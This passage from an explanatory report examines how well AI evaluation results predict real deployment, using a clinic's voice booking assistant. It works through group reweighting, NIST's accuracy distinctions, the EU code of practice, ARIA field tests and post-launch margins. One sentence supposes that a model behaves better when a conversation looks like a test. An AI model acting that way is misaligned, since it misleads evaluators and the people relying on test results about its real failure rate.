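Reweighting doesn't add evidence, though. The 100 Spanish requests made up a tenth of the company's result but account for 70% of the clinic's, so chance affects the clinic's result much more. The 95% interval is about 2 to 4% around the company's 3%, and about 4.5 to 13.5% around the clinic's 9%. If the company had tested 300 English and 700 Spanish requests, the clinic's interval would have been about 7 to 11%.

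The formula also helps with a question that NIST leaves to each organisation in the Playbook, which is how much distribution shift is acceptable. One can measure the shift as the share of test cases that would have to move to another group for the test to match real use. In the example, this is 60%. The overall failure rate can then differ between test and use by no more than

shift × (highest group failure rate − lowest group failure rate).

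For the clinic, that is 60% × 10 points, or 6 points, which is exactly the difference between 3% and 9%. If the clinic could accept a rise of only 1 point, it could accept a shift of up to 10%. If both groups failed equally often, any mix would be acceptable. An auditor therefore needs to know both the size of a shift and how much the failure rates vary between groups.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

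Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group is the same in the test and in use. This may be false because a group can contain very different cases. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 Spanish speakers called from quiet rooms, where 5% of requests failed, and 20 called from the street, where 40% failed. Their combined failure rate is the 12% in the table. If half of the clinic's Spanish-speaking patients call from the street, the group's failure rate is 22.5%, and the rate for all requests is about 16% instead of 9%.

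The clinic could split spoken Spanish into two groups and reweight again. But each split leaves fewer test cases per group, and the 40% for street calls already comes from only 20 people. The clinic should split a group only if it has reason to think failure rates differ within it.

The failure rates can also change in ways that no grouping would correct for. The company may update the model, or patients may learn to speak to the assistant in short sentences. If the model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, it will fail less often in the test than in use. The clinic may be able to detect this from the realism win rate, but it can't use that rate to work out the true failure rates.

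The other assumption is that the company tested every group. Suppose 5% of the clinic's real requests come from callers who switch between Spanish and English, and the company tested no such calls. The formula then includes an unknown failure rate. If the other 95% fail at the expected 9%, they contribute about 8.6 percentage points. The untested calls add nothing if they all succeed and 5 points if they all fail, so the overall failure rate is between about 8.6% and 13.6%.

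This range allows for any failure rate in the untested share, and it is narrow enough to be useful because that share is small. If the company had tested no Spanish, the clinic could conclude only that its failure rate would be between 0.6% and 70.6%. The company's original test, which used only typed English, leaves the clinic with roughly this much uncertainty.

### Accuracy on a test and accuracy beyond it

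Even within one group, a test contains only some of the requests people could make. NIST addresses this in AI 800-3, which its *New Report* summarised in February 2026, by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose the clinic tests its assistant five times on each of 200 recorded requests. The assistant gets 180 right every time and 20 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, and further runs on the same requests would not change it. The best estimate of its generalized accuracy is also 90%, but with an interval of about 86 to 94%, because another 200 requests might include more or fewer hard ones.

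Evaluators often report one average without specifying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST, the usual way of calculating uncertainty, from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. When NIST compared methods using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its model beat a rival on a certain test without giving buyers good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

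NIST also tried a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty.

The evaluator estimates all abilities and difficulties together from the full table of results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, this gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

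On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, the clinic should look at which calls fail to learn what the assistant finds difficult, rather than rely on its receptionists to guess.

The same average score can also hide different problems. The models scored roughly 83% on both reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task, while their performance varied more from question to question on the table task. This difference would matter to patients, because someone who calls back will probably succeed if the assistant fails at random on a tenth of its attempts, but not if it always fails on a tenth of requests and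 theirs is one of them.

NIST's distinction makes it harder to overstate what a test shows, but generalized accuracy still applies only to questions "similar to those in the benchmark". If every test question is in typed English, the test represents only typed English questions. A better estimate of accuracy on those questions would not give the clinic the failure rate it needs for its calls in spoken Spanish.

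### Reporting the difference

Testers who can't estimate the effect of a difference between testing and deployment can at least describe it. The European Commission's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models includes this approach. Appendix 3 requires providers to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary defines external validity as an evaluation being "suitably calibrated" so that its results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside that setting.

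Unlike NIST's wording, this definition doesn't require a good proxy to resemble the thing it stands for. Suppose the company has supplied assistants to ten clinics, and in each of them, spoken requests failed about four times as often as typed ones. A typed test would then be a useful proxy for an eleventh clinic's telephone line, even though typing is very unlike a telephone call. Likewise, a realistic test is a poor proxy if nobody knows how its results relate to results in use.

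The Commission suggests three ways providers might show external validity, but doesn't prescribe any of them. Providers could document the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it diverges from the real-world context. The last is close to NIST's advice in the Playbook to document differences. The glossary gives eleven examples for internal validity, including large samples and checks that test questions haven't leaked into training, but only these three for external validity.

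The code is more specific about what a provider must send to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Along with the results, the provider has to report:

- how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it
- its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems
- how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings
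- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold.

The last item is the most valuable for judging similarity, because the provider has to say in advance what would make its evidence unreliable. If one of these conditions arises, the provider must update its report. It must also do so if developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations. So if a company based its case on typed conversations and customers began to connect the model to telephones, it might have to test again. (The code covers only systemic risks, so wrong bookings alone wouldn't trigger this duty.)

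Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they are too few to reveal what it leaves out. A tenth of the 1,000 requests in the company's test were in Spanish, yet five random samples would include no Spanish about 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

As with NIST's advice, documenting a difference doesn't limit its size. "Suitably calibrated" implies that the description isn't enough if the results are a bad proxy, but the code doesn't specify how good the proxy must be. The clinic could make its own report more useful by adding an estimate for each difference:

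| Difference | Evidence | Estimated change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish instead of English | 200 Spanish test items | 2 to 10 points more |
| Speech instead of typing | The same requests from human and machine transcripts | 3 to 8 points more |
| The real calendar instead of a copy | None | Unknown |

This table shows where the next test would help most. But adding up the rows can give the wrong total, because the effects of the differences can overlap. In Ray and colleagues' tests of voice assistants, noise, accents and interruptions together lowered the average success rate by 17 points, although their separate effects add up to 22. Two differences could also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, as when a child speaks while a slow calendar is processing a cancellation.

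### NIST's comparison of laboratory and field tests

An estimate of the difference is still a prediction, and checking it requires measuring what happens in use. *NIST benchmark reliability*, in which researchers who tested 14 leading models comment on a NIST draft, points to a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their results in deployment.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme compares results from different kinds of tests. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2024) sets out three levels of testing, with the same tasks at each. *Model testing* checks whether an application can do what it is supposed to do. In *red teaming*, people try to make it fail. *Field testing* examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot,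 in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, to plan meals and to plan travel.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, present results for one application per task, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and expert labels for 196 sessions. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable. The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing.

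Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The users may have missed problems that the experts noticed. The application may handle single automated prompts poorly. Or the prompts in model testing may not represent how people plan meals. The last explanation is plausible because all eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone who wanted them as raw as possible. Field testers planned meals around their own diets and preferences, with no limit on the number of messages.

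The detailed scores that NIST (2025) published make it possible to check the first explanation. Experts also labelled the field testers' conversations, and five of their questions were the same at every level. Averaging the scores for only those five questions gives:

| Experts' average risk score | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
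| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The meal planner's risk score still falls by more than half from model testing to field testing, even though experts judged both. The drop therefore can't be mainly due to users missing problems, and must come largely from differences in the conversations.

For the travel planner, the score rises from 0.72 to 2.13. NIST warns against comparing applications with one another because each had a different task. But comparing scores within each column shows that one application looked safer in model testing than in field testing, while another looked much riskier. A clinic couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every laboratory score.

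These results come from a pilot, and NIST hasn't calculated their uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in model testing came from small samples. They also set each application's overall risk score to the highest of its three levels, so the meal planner's overall score is 6.30 regardless of its field results. Using the highest score is a cautious way to look for problems, but it would poorly predict how often ordinary users will encounter them.

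ARIA's field tests also only approximate real use. NIST describes them as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". Participants followed instructions that began "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and afterwards rated how likely they were to cook it. The television task uses spoilers as a stand-in for other information that an application should withhold, such as personal data. Even if an application kept the end of a series secret, a clinic would need separate evidence that it would do the same with a patient's appointments.

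The pilot also did not test a prediction. After the testing, NIST chose which questions would count towards the score, though it may choose them at the design stage in future. Williams and colleagues came closer to testing a prediction when they made forecasts from ChatGPT conversations and checked them against the rates after release. If a developer publishes a record of such checks, buyers can use it to judge the developer's next forecast.

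### Why results from real use are hard to get

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) explains why it is difficult for a deployer to skip the pseudo-real tests and count failures after launch instead. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 with experts from government, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers. It collects the problems that practitioners report but does not measure how common each one is.

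One obstacle is the lack of *ground truth*, a reliable record of what the right answer was. Such records are often late, expensive or unavailable. The clinic's calendar may show an appointment for Thursday at ten, but not whether the patient asked for that time. The clinic may discover a mistake three weeks later, when she arrives on Friday, or never, if she goes elsewhere.

Complaints are a poor substitute. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. People may also not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. Suppose 90 of the clinic's first 1,000 requests fail and a third of the affected patients complain. The clinic counts 30 complaints, a rate of 3%, which matches what the company reported before launch. The clinic would conclude that the test had been accurate, although the true rate was 9%.

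Picking calls at random and having someone compare each recording with the calendar would work better. But this takes staff time, and recordings of medical calls need strict protection. Rao and colleagues list both cost and privacy among the obstacles. One participant complained that approval for a field study can take months, even when the study is exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

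Deployers also find it hard to detect *drift*, a gradual change in the cases a system handles or in how well it performs. Changes in the mix of cases are easier to monitor. The clinic can count Spanish calls without knowing whether any of them succeeded, then use the reweighting formula to update the expected failure rate. If the Spanish share rises from 70 to 85%, that rate rises from 9 to 10.5%. But the clinic can't detect a change in the failure rate within a group, for instance after an update to the speech recogniser, without checking the outcomes of calls.

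Participants in the workshops also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Without a threshold, the clinic could measure a failure rate of 9% against the company's 3% and still have no agreed basis for saying that the test did not represent real use.

### A margin fixed in advance

A *margin* is the largest difference between the test result and the result in use that an organisation will accept. If the clinic sets a margin before launch, "similar" becomes a claim that is either true or false. The clinic can calculate the margin by subtracting the test result from the limit it has already chosen for wrong bookings. Suppose the company has improved the assistant, and a new test with the clinic's own mix of calls finds 20 wrong bookings in 2,000 calls, or 1%. The clinic's limit is 2%, so it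 sets the margin at 1 percentage point.

After launch, the clinic checks a random sample of real calls and calculates the 95% interval for the increase in wrong bookings. The test passes if the whole interval is below the margin, and fails if the whole interval is above it.

| Real calls checked | Wrong bookings | Increase over the test | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6 (1.5%) | 0.5 points | −0.8 to 1.8 | Undecided |
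| 2,000 | 24 (1.2%) | 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | Pass |
| 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 2.0 points | 1.1 to 2.9 | Fail |

The increase in the first row isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the conditions are similar. With only 400 calls, the true increase could be 1.8 points, almost twice the margin. If a standard accepted the lack of a significant difference as proof of similarity, companies could pass most easily by checking very few calls. Requiring the whole interval to be below the margin puts the burden of proof on whoever claims similarity.

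The clinic has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at the 3% in the last row and decide that an increase of 3 points is acceptable. It should also decide beforehand how to group and count the calls, because if it could exclude noisy calls afterwards, it could pass almost any test.

Checking 2,000 calls at three minutes each takes about 100 hours, which is a lot for a small clinic. If a better assistant had made wrong bookings in only 0.5% of test calls, the margin would be 1.5 points, and the clinic could check far fewer calls to show that the increase was smaller than that.

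A single margin for all calls can hide serious problems. If callers over 80 make up 5% of the total and their rate of wrong bookings rises by 10 points, the overall rate rises by only half a point. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. In the earlier example, the clinic expected failures in 2% of typed English requests and 12% of spoken Spanish ones. If it found 9% in both groups, the overall rate would be 9%, as predicted, even though the prediction was wrong for both groups. The clinic should therefore compare each large group separately, and also set margins for small groups that it has reason to protect.

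Rare and serious errors need another approach. If the clinic checks 2,000 calls and finds none that disclosed one patient's visit to another patient, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or three in 2,000. Checking enough calls to rule out such disclosures could cost more than a technical block on the patients' records.

The European Commission's code already requires providers to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the limitations of their assessments, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider whose past forecasts were often too low by half would therefore have to leave more room than one whose forecasts had been accurate. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the provider chooses its size. But the provider has to write down its choice and reasons and explain them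 to the AI Office, and an official can challenge them.

An obvious weakness of this approach is that the result comes after launch, when patients have already received the wrong appointments. The clinic can avoid most of the harm by checking the first calls while a receptionist still approves every booking. It would score the assistant's uncorrected proposals and stop requiring her approval only if the result passed. An auditor could then ask for the prediction, the margin and the plan for checking before launch, and return later for the result.

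### Who has the data

Predicting the failure rate in use requires the failure rate for each group of test cases and each group's share of real use, and no single organisation is likely to have both. The company has its model's test results for each group. The clinic knows who calls and can find out whether the bookings were right. The supplier of the voice software may hold the transcripts. An outside evaluator usually has none of this unless one of the others provides it.

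Rao and colleagues found the same division across the industry. One of the papers they reviewed reports that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use or passes on information from its customers. Another warns that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing. Some organisations don't know which AI services their own staff use, because employees use personal accounts.

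Participants also mentioned trade secrets and a lack of incentives to report incidents as reasons companies keep information to themselves. The European Commission's code requires providers to monitor their models after release, including in any systems they deploy that are built on those models. For systems that other firms build, the code suggests methods such as collecting feedback from users and following public forums. A provider couldn't use either method to learn what share of a clinic's calls are in Spanish.

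The calculation needs much less data than a company might ask for, and the clinic doesn't have to hand over any recordings. If the company publishes its failure rates by group, the clinic can multiply them by each group's share of its calls without disclosing those shares. After launch, the clinic can send back a short table of calls and wrong bookings in each group, which the company can use to improve its next forecast.

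Even such a table can reveal too much if the groups are small. In a village, a row for callers over 90 who ask for the kidney specialist might describe one person. The clinic could merge small groups before sharing the table, but the company would then learn less about the patients for whom the test was most likely to be wrong.

Another option is for a third party to test the models on data their developers can't see. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme called AITE, in which researchers and other experts can contribute data sets and tasks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST tests leading models on the data without giving the developers access to it, and tells contributors how the models compare. A group of clinics could contribute Spanish requests from the calls of patients who had agreed to it, with names and dates of birth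 replaced. The clinics would learn which model handles such requests best, but each would still have to measure how its own telephone line, calendar and callers change the result.
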